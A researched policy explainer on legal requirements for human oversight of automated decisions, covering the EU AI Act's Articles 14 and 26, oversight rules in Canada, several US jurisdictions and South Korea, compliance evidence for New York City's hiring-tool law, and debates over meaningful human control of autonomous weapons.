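On one reading, Article 14 requires only that effective oversight be possible. People must be able to oversee the system effectively ("can"), and the provider must ensure that they are "enabled" to do the five things on the list. Oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks but need not succeed. The provider's duties also apply before the system goes on sale, when the software company cannot know how attentive a particular chain's recruiters will be. If their later inattention put the company in breach, its compliance would depend on people it neither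 employs nor supervises. Article 26 likewise specifies the qualities and support that overseers need, but not a rate at which they must catch errors. Where the legislators wanted to require a human act every time, as with face matches, they did so explicitly.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls Article 14 a "capability standard", under which a human does not have to be present but must be able to override the system.

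The word "effectively" suggests that Article 14 requires oversight that works in practice, since it would add very little if a functioning stop button and a good manual were enough. The article's stated purpose supports the same reading, because an arrangement that never prevents any harm does not minimise risk, especially the risks that remain after all other safeguards are applied. EU courts often interpret a law in the light of its purpose, as the CJEU did when it treated SCHUFA's score as a decision. *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble also gives some support, as it provides that oversight measures "should guarantee", where appropriate, that the system responds to its human operator and that the overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

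Baum and Laux are close to this position, since they expect an overseer's interventions to reduce the system's risks substantially. They acknowledge that deciding how much reduction is enough is itself difficult.

The capability reading fits the wording better. Even the guarantee described in the preamble covers only competent people and a responsive system, not whether those people will catch the errors. But the capability has to exist under working conditions. If well-trained recruiters with a normal caseload cannot tell the tool's good rejections from its bad ones, the provider has not enabled them to oversee it, whatever controls it gives them. Results therefore matter on both readings, because repeated failure is evidence that the capability was missing.

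The readings lead to different results when people could catch errors but don't. For example, the chain's recruiters might catch 80 of 100 planted errors in a trial but only 5 of every 100 real ones at work. If the law requires only that people be able to catch errors, the software company has probably complied, and the chain may have too, unless the drop shows that it failed to support its staff. If the law requires oversight that works, at least one of them is in breach. No court has had to decide which reading is correct.

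Whichever reading prevails, regulators will find it easier to check that a company appointed and trained an overseer than that the overseer can override the system. Bauer considers such procedures a poor proxy for that ability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations.

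### The technical standard

Article 14 leaves many practical questions open, such as how quickly an overseer must be able to react, and technical standards are supposed to answer them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European harmonised standards translate the Act's legal requirements into technical specifications, and that standards bodies are developing them for human oversight, among other subjects. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

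The draft standard on oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment on 7 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and the German comment period ended on 7 October. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it should help the software company more than the supermarket chain.

The draft's table of contents, also published by DIN, covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open, including reaction times, overload, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also has a section on limits to the risk that remains when a provider leaves measures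 to the deployer, which could restrict how far the software company may rely on its instruction manual. The draft includes mechanisms to keep the human reviewers of face matches independent.

It also has a section on testing for automation bias, besides one on awareness of it. The testing section could turn out to be the most important part, because a provider that has to test for automation bias must find out how people actually behave with its system. That would bring compliance closer to the reading that requires oversight to work, though how close will depend largely on how demanding the test is.

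The standards are late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary procedure to speed them up. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote that would normally follow and deal with the comments in the next version. Using this procedure for the oversight draft would give providers a standard sooner, but the first edition might contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

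A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that voting on it closed in June 2026, but lists it as not yet harmonised. The comment period for ISO/IEC 42105, an international draft on human oversight, ended in February, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The draft offers guidance, and following it would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity.

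The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, among others. It could use them to state clearly whether a provider has to show that oversight works, although the CJEU's interpretation would prevail.

### Fines and regulators

A breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which reproduces the amended penalty rules, applies this maximum to both providers' and deployers' duties. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the software company had 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would be €3 million.

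National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, will do most of the enforcement. But the AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, and systems that belong to the largest online platforms and search engines. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explanation by the Slovenian regulator, notes that national authorities keep control of systems used in the administration of justice or by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

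This arrangement can split the investigation of a single oversight failure between two regulators. If the software company built the hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company, while a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain. An investigator would need to determine whether the interface or the staffing caused the mistaken rejections, but the AI Office would be responsible only for the interface and the national authority only for the staffing. A national authority that suspects the provider is at fault can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

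The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff and order a company to provide access to its system. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel a company to cooperate or comply with a decision.

### When the duties begin

High-risk systems in the listed uses were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that some countries had been slow to set up their regulators. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

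Even then, Article 14 may not apply in full to products. The Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery has moved almost entirely out of the AI Act, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

A further exemption covers systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, also stresses this point. The relevant date is when the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that type and model. If the software company releases its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers in 2028 and later without meeting the duties. How much the exemption matters will depend on which software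 updates count as significant changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

As of December 2026, no provider has yet had to comply with Article 14, and no deployer with Article 26. There are no fines or compliance records to examine, and no study can have measured how the duties affect decisions. Companies that prepare early may show how they understand the rules, but they are volunteers and probably more careful than most. For now, evidence has to come from experiments with similar tasks and from human oversight rules that already apply elsewhere.

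The effects will be difficult to measure even after December 2027. Hiring tools that must comply will be on sale alongside older, exempt ones, but the two groups will also differ in design. If recruiters catch more errors with the new tools, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the law.

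## What do laws outside the European Union require, and have organisations complied?

Outside the EU, oversight laws differ most in whether they still apply when an organisation adds a person to the process. Canada's rules for automated decisions in the federal government still apply when an official makes the final decision, and for the most serious decisions an official must make it. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias, but an employer can avoid this by giving the software's score less weight than something else, such as a manager's opinion. Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement are more like the New York law, because they don't apply to decisions with enough human involvement.

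### Laws that require a person

In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a policy in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into service. The assessment is an online questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, according to GCwiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

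The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, including one with a human in the loop. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign each decision. The weakness is that each department fills in the questionnaire that determines its own systems' impact levels. If it rates a benefits system as having a moderate rather than a high impact, it no longer needs a human to make the final decision.

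Washington State's facial recognition law covers only state and local agencies and took effect on 1 July 2021, as LexBlog reported. The section reproduced in Washington State Legislature's *Meaningful human review* (2023) requires agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" of decisions they make with facial recognition if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. These include decisions about loans, housing, jobs, health care, criminal justice, and access to food and water. Counsel Stack's *Meaningful human review* (2026) lists the section as current law.

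The statute's definition of meaningful human review is not very demanding. Justia's *2021 Revised Code of Washington* (2021) defines it as review or oversight by one or more people who have had the required training and have the authority to alter the decision. The definition doesn't mention what they must look at, or whether they must look before the decision takes effect. Suppose a housing agency's software matches an applicant's face to that of someone banned from its buildings. A trained official who glances at the match and clicks "confirm" arguably satisfies the definition, because she could have changed the result. Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* made a similar criticism, that agencies may use facial recognition to deny people basic services as long as a trained person has the power to overturn the machine's decision. A court might still decide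 that "meaningful" requires more than a glance.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law is more specific than the Canadian rule, which requires a human but no particular expertise, though it sets no minimum time for reading the file.

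South Korea's AI Basic Act, which resembles the EU's approach, took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and loan screening. Companies that offer such systems must, among other duties, have people manage and supervise them. The act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop could be enough. It also doesn't exempt a system merely because a person makes the final decision, although whether such systems are covered will depend largely on how the government classifies them.

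### Laws that apply only when software dominates

California's privacy regulations take the opposite approach from its insurance law. They give people rights when a business uses automated technology for a significant decision about them, such as whether to offer a job or a loan, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if the business involves a person who knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

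These conditions are close to the three requirements that Green drew from rules on "meaningful" human input, and they are stricter than Washington's definition. The official who glanced at the face match would probably not meet the second condition. But no business has to appoint such a reviewer, because the definition only determines which businesses must give people a notice, an explanation and a chance to opt out.

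A business that leaves the decision to software does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

Colorado has chosen to let people appeal but not opt out. Its 2024 AI act never took effect in its original form. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and the Attorney General then said he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was on the way. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

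The new Colorado law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, so a lender can't avoid the law merely by having a loan officer act on the tool's score. An applicant who is refused can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools.

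New York City's law on hiring tools is the easiest of these laws to avoid. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) doesn't require a human to make the decision. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race at least once a year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

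The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. An employer is covered if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a manager.

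Suppose a supermarket chain ranks applicants for a job in Manhattan by combining a software score, their experience and a manager's rating. If the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the chain needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, or to equal thirds, it doesn't need one, although the software is the same and the ranking may hardly change. Read literally, the rule doesn't require the other criteria to come from a person, so an employer might avoid the audit by combining two software scores of equal weight. The employer would still be covered if it first used one score alone to discard half the applications, because the rules also treat early screening as an employment decision.

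| Rule | Main requirement | Can adding a person take an organisation outside it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal directive | A human makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | No | In effect since April 2019 |
| Washington State, facial recognition | Trained people with authority review serious decisions | No | In force since July 2021 |
| California, health insurance | Only a qualified clinician decides that care is not medically necessary | No | In force since January 2025 |
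| South Korea, AI Basic Act | People supervise high-impact AI | Not under the act's text | In force since January 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Yes, if the person meets three conditions | Duties on automated decisions due by January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Human review after some adverse decisions | Only if the tool no longer materially influences the decision | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
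| New York City, Local Law 144 | Annual bias audit and notice to candidates | Yes, if the score no longer dominates | Enforced since July 2023 |

This kind of exit isn't necessarily a flaw. If a Californian lender avoids the privacy regulations by employing reviewers who meet all three conditions, its applicants lose a notice and an opt-out but gain a person who really considers their case. In New York, an employer has to do much less to avoid the law, and outsiders can't see the weights that determine whether the law applies.

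### What New York employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, is the main attempt to measure how employers responded to Local Law 144. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of large internship providers and companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students searched for the audits and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any mistakes.

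Researchers found bias audits from 18 of the 391 employers they sampled (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

Compliance rates cannot be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many of the employers the law covered. If it covered only the 14 with audits, every covered employer recruiting in New York had published one. If it covered all 267, about 95% had failed to. The researchers used the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer might not use such a tool, give the score too little weight to be covered, be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the audit on its website.

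The students may have missed notices and audits that existed. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in unsuccessful searches for a notice and 19 for an audit. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and the replies revealed two audits that everyone had missed. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, and employers of warehouse or shop workers may behave differently.

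The replies to those emails are the closest thing to direct evidence about the discretion clause. Only 26 of the 391 employers answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. An employer that used no hiring software could truthfully give that answer, as could one that had adjusted its weights. One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but did not use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, so even a published audit doesn't prove that the law applied.

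Employers had a financial reason to stay outside the law. An audit compares how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8, and American regulators generally treat anything lower as evidence of possible discrimination. Publishing a low ratio could therefore help a rejected candidate sue. The fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

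Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers mainly published favourable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered a larger collection, consisting of every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, which can each contain dozens of ratios, but plainly some employers and software vendors did publish unfavourable results.

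More than a year of further searching found few additional employers. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. The gap between these figures may overstate non-compliance, because tracking software may only store applications and some of these companies may not recruit in New York.

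They found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could identify a 2024 successor for only 13. An organisation that published a report in 2023 had presumably accepted that the law might apply to its tool, so a missing successor is stronger evidence of non-compliance than a missing first audit. Even so, the organisation may have stopped using the tool or given it less weight in its decisions.

*Null Compliance* notes that the clause could also have reduced algorithmic bias in hiring if it led employers to rely less on hiring software, although the people who took over might discriminate more or less than the software did. Nobody has measured that. The paper still proposes removing most of the discretion by applying the law to any tool that produces a score or ranking from candidates' data, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Canada's directive already takes roughly this approach to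 government decisions.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, ineffective between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but when auditors called its 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

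The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data used and how companies had posted their results. The city had not fully investigated these, so they don't establish that the law was broken 17 times, but the gap between the two reviews is hard to explain by differences of opinion alone.

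The state audit is limited evidence about the discretion clause. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had done at least part of what the law required. The Comptroller's staff showed that the city missed faults in published audits, but reviewing these companies could not show how many others had wrongly decided that they didn't need an audit.

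The city told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because its hotline lost most of the test complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so benefits from strict enforcement, point out that the law allows the city to look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

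To test the discretion clause, an investigator would need to identify the hiring tools used by employers that have published nothing, and compare the weight these employers say they give the tools' scores with their actual decisions. Outside researchers can't compel employers to disclose this information, but the city's department may be able to because its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a tougher approach in general. In November 2026, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, described a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It gives algorithmic decision-making as an example of Levine's priorities, but so far there seems to be no public case in which the city has challenged an employer's claim that its tool was not covered.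 The city council has separately used the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) to order a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Enforcement of the other mandates

Much less is known about compliance with the other laws, partly because several are new. The duties in California's privacy regulations do not yet apply to existing uses of automated decisions, and Colorado's law has not taken effect. When it does, only the state's Attorney General will be able to enforce it, so a consumer denied a human review won't be able to sue. The Attorney General must also write detailed rules, which could determine how much a reviewer has to do.

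South Korea's government said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year, so a lack of fines in 2026 doesn't show whether companies complied. Even after that, the government can fine a company for failing to supervise a high-impact system only if the company disobeys an order to correct the failure. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

Canada has had the longest time to build a compliance record. The government has reviewed the directive several times. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) discusses problems with the directive's scope, the peer review of systems, and the timing of published impact assessments. None of the review's headings concerns whether the officials who make final decisions examine the system's output. Published assessments can show that a department promised that a human would decide,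 but not how often the human disagreed with the system.

There seems to be no published count of how many decisions people reviewed or changed under Washington's facial recognition law or California's rule on medical necessity. Neither law lets organisations avoid coverage the way New York's does, so a researcher would at least know which decisions should have had a human reviewer. But agencies and insurers hold the case files, which would be difficult to get.

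## What does "meaningful human control" of a weapon mean?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or exactly where and when. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, sensors measure properties such as heat, shape or speed. The weapon fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of tank. By this definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot chooses each target from a distance isn't one, however sophisticated it is.

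When an officer on a warship in the open sea expects an attack, she can switch the ship's anti-missile gun to automatic, so that it fires at any small, fast object heading for the ship. Phalanx, which Defense One (2021) gave as an example of the few autonomous weapons then in use, works roughly like this. The officer doesn't know which missile will come or when, but she knows that whatever the gun hits will almost certainly be a missile close to the ship, and she can switch the gun off.

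A commander might launch an armed drone at noon. It would circle over a town until six and strike trucks of a model that the enemy uses to carry soldiers. He would know as little as the officer about what will set off a strike, but his ignorance would be much more dangerous, because people in the town drive the same model.

### Pressing the button

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) explain in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* why requiring a person to press a button before every strike isn't enough to give them meaningful control. In their example, a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Her control is "far from meaningful" because she knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Her position is much like that of the clerk who confirms every loan refusal with a red flag next to it.

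A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also presses a button because of what a machine shows him. Sensors and computers supply all his information, he may have only seconds to decide, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still consider him in control, because he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. The officer on the ship doesn't press a button for each missile, yet she seems to have more control than the person watching the light bulb. Pressing a button for each shot is therefore not enough to give a person control, and it may not be necessary.

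### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013). The group shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. A group of experts had already warned of "the loss of human control" in 2010, as the UN's disarmament research institute notes in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*.

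Article 36 was responding to British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was only a small technical step, and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The group pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing.

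Article 36 named three requirements for meaningful control. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The drone's commander satisfies the second requirement when he launches it, and might satisfy the third. He cannot satisfy the first, because at noon the drone has no particular truck as its target.

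The group also insisted on control over each "individual attack". One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a background paper for a later UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) stressed that it had offered the phrase to structure a debate rather than settle it. Others have since tried to define the phrase.

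### What would make control meaningful?

Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, started from how armed forces control existing weapons. They concluded that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers must also have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators must be properly trained.

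This account doesn't require one person to know everything. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers and staff who approved it, and each of them answers for their own part. The account also doesn't require a way to call the weapon back. Horowitz and Scharre criticise a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, under which a commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. They argue that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock couldn't be stopped in flight.

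*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. According to the theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street may know he ought to help and still be unable to go out. His behavior comes from his own mind, but it doesn't respond to the reason he recognizes. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapts the theory into two conditions for meaningful human control.

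Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the commander would want to hold fire because children were present, the system must hold fire. It must also respond to the right feature of the world. They describe software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It therefore failed when shown a husky in the snow.

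Their naval example is a British defence system that treated an incoming Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands War because France, an ally, used the same type, although Argentina had fired this one. The history is doubtful, since Britain seems to have fitted Goalkeeper, the system they name, only after that war. But the example still illustrates the condition, because the crew wanted to stop enemy missiles and the system instead checked whether a missile was a type that allies used, which is a poor way to identify an enemy missile.

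The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding "responsibility gaps", in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

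The ICRC focuses on where and how people use the weapon. It argues that because an autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, the commander must judge in advance whether every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC would therefore ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would probably exclude a weapon that keeps learning after launch and so changes what it fires at. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to fire it, but only the second is a lawful target.

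For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposes four kinds of limit:

- They could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank doesn't change its status in this way.
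- Their use would have limits on duration, area and scale, including the number of strikes. The ICRC's 2021 position explains that such limits help people exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
- People could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Where that is impossible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

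Article 36 justifies the limits on time and area by arguing that, in equally complex surroundings, a longer operation over a larger area is less predictable and so gives the user less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change. But the surroundings also make a big difference, and a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a few streets.

### The ship and the town

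The ship's gun would normally count as under meaningful human control on all three accounts. Horowitz and Scharre found that at least 30 countries had supervised defences broadly like this. People control them by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching it so that they can switch it off. The gun also fits the ICRC's limits, because missiles are military by nature and the open sea usually contains few civilians. It probably meets the tracking condition, because a small object moving fast towards the ship is nearly always something the officer wants to stop. It meets the tracing condition if she understands what mistakes the gun might make and accepts responsibility for them.

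That approval depends on the surroundings. If friendly aircraft were flying near the ship, "fast and approaching" would no longer be a good substitute for "enemy missile", and the officer would have less control over whom the same gun killed. In 2003, during the Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system did shoot down two coalition aircraft, killing the pilots.

The drone over the town would be unacceptable under all three accounts, for different reasons. For Horowitz and Scharre, the commander lacks the information to ensure that a strike at four o'clock is lawful, even if he knew at noon who was driving the trucks. Under the tracking condition, the problem is that the drone responds to the truck's shape, which, like the snow behind the wolves, is an unreliable sign of the target. If the town has 200 trucks of this model, the enemy is using ten, and each is equally likely to pass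 under the drone, even a flawless truck detector would pick a civilian one 19 times out of 20. The ICRC would object that the trucks are military only while soldiers use them, that civilians are everywhere, and that the situation can change a lot in six hours.

The verdicts differ if the commander programs the drone to strike only an enemy air-defence radar, which the drone recognises by its signal. The radar is military by nature and hard to confuse with anything civilian. Horowitz and Scharre could accept this drone if the commander knew the area well, his forces had tested the weapon, and he had good grounds to expect that a strike would cause little civilian harm. They wouldn't much mind that he couldn't call it back. It is less certain whether the drone meets the tracking condition. If the enemy parked the radar beside a hospital, the commander would have a strong reason to hold fire,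 but a drone that detects only the signal would not respond to that reason. The ICRC's proposed limits would rule out the mission because civilians live in the town, even if the flight were cut to ten minutes.

*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) argues against imposing one rule on all weapons. It suggests that anti-missile defences may need less strict human control than weapons that look for targets in populated areas.

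Accounts of meaningful human control disagree about a commander who knows that his drone can't tell soldiers' trucks from families' trucks and launches it anyway to gain an advantage. The ICRC's limits would forbid the attack whatever he knew, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the weapon is under meaningful human control. It responds to his reasons, bad as they are, and he is plainly to blame for the deaths. In their view, control is necessary for acceptable use of a weapon but doesn't guarantee it. Their account is better at identifying who is responsible than at deciding which attacks to permit, so a treaty based on it would still need the ordinary law of war.

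### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" that appears to settle a problem but leaves it open. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is more critical. It argues that states' insistence on this principle is a major reason they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a dozen years without agreeing on common measures.

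Article 36 replies that the adjective hardly matters, because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would raise the same question of which elements of control people need. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) sees some benefit in an imprecise standard when many countries have to agree on rules for a new technology, but wants a minimum interpretation to limit the vagueness. The law of war already depends on vague terms. For example, it forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, with no formula for what counts as excessive.

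Vagueness alone is therefore a weak reason to reject the phrase, but a better reason not to rely on it alone. Governments that agreed to it could still disagree about the drone that attacks radars, just as the three accounts do. The ICRC's limits would settle more cases. An inspector can much more easily check whether a drone switches itself off after ten minutes than whether someone's control over it was meaningful. But these limits are also vague in places, such as how far away civilians must be.

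### Does it add anything to the law of war?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. If an autonomous weapon can meet these requirements, it isn't obvious why the law should also require human control. Some people see human control as only a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with IHL. Others consider it a new rule that a weapon could break even while meeting every existing requirement.

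Horowitz and Scharre leave this question open, but list three concerns that existing rules may not fully cover. If a weapon that normally works well strikes the wrong target, perhaps nobody is accountable, because no human chose that target. Some decisions, such as weighing civilian deaths against military gain, are moral judgements that people arguably ought to make themselves. A weapon that is lawful when it works properly could also do enormous damage when it malfunctions, because it might strike many wrong targets.

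Article 36's more specific answer concerns the word "attack". IHL requires people to make legal judgements about each attack, but does not say how large or long an attack can be. Suppose the drone makes eight strikes in its six hours over the town. If each strike is an attack, the commander should judge all eight separately, but if the whole flight is a single attack, one decision at noon covers them all. Greater autonomy could encourage armed forces to define "attack" so broadly that the required judgement means very little, and a rule about meaningful control would help prevent that.

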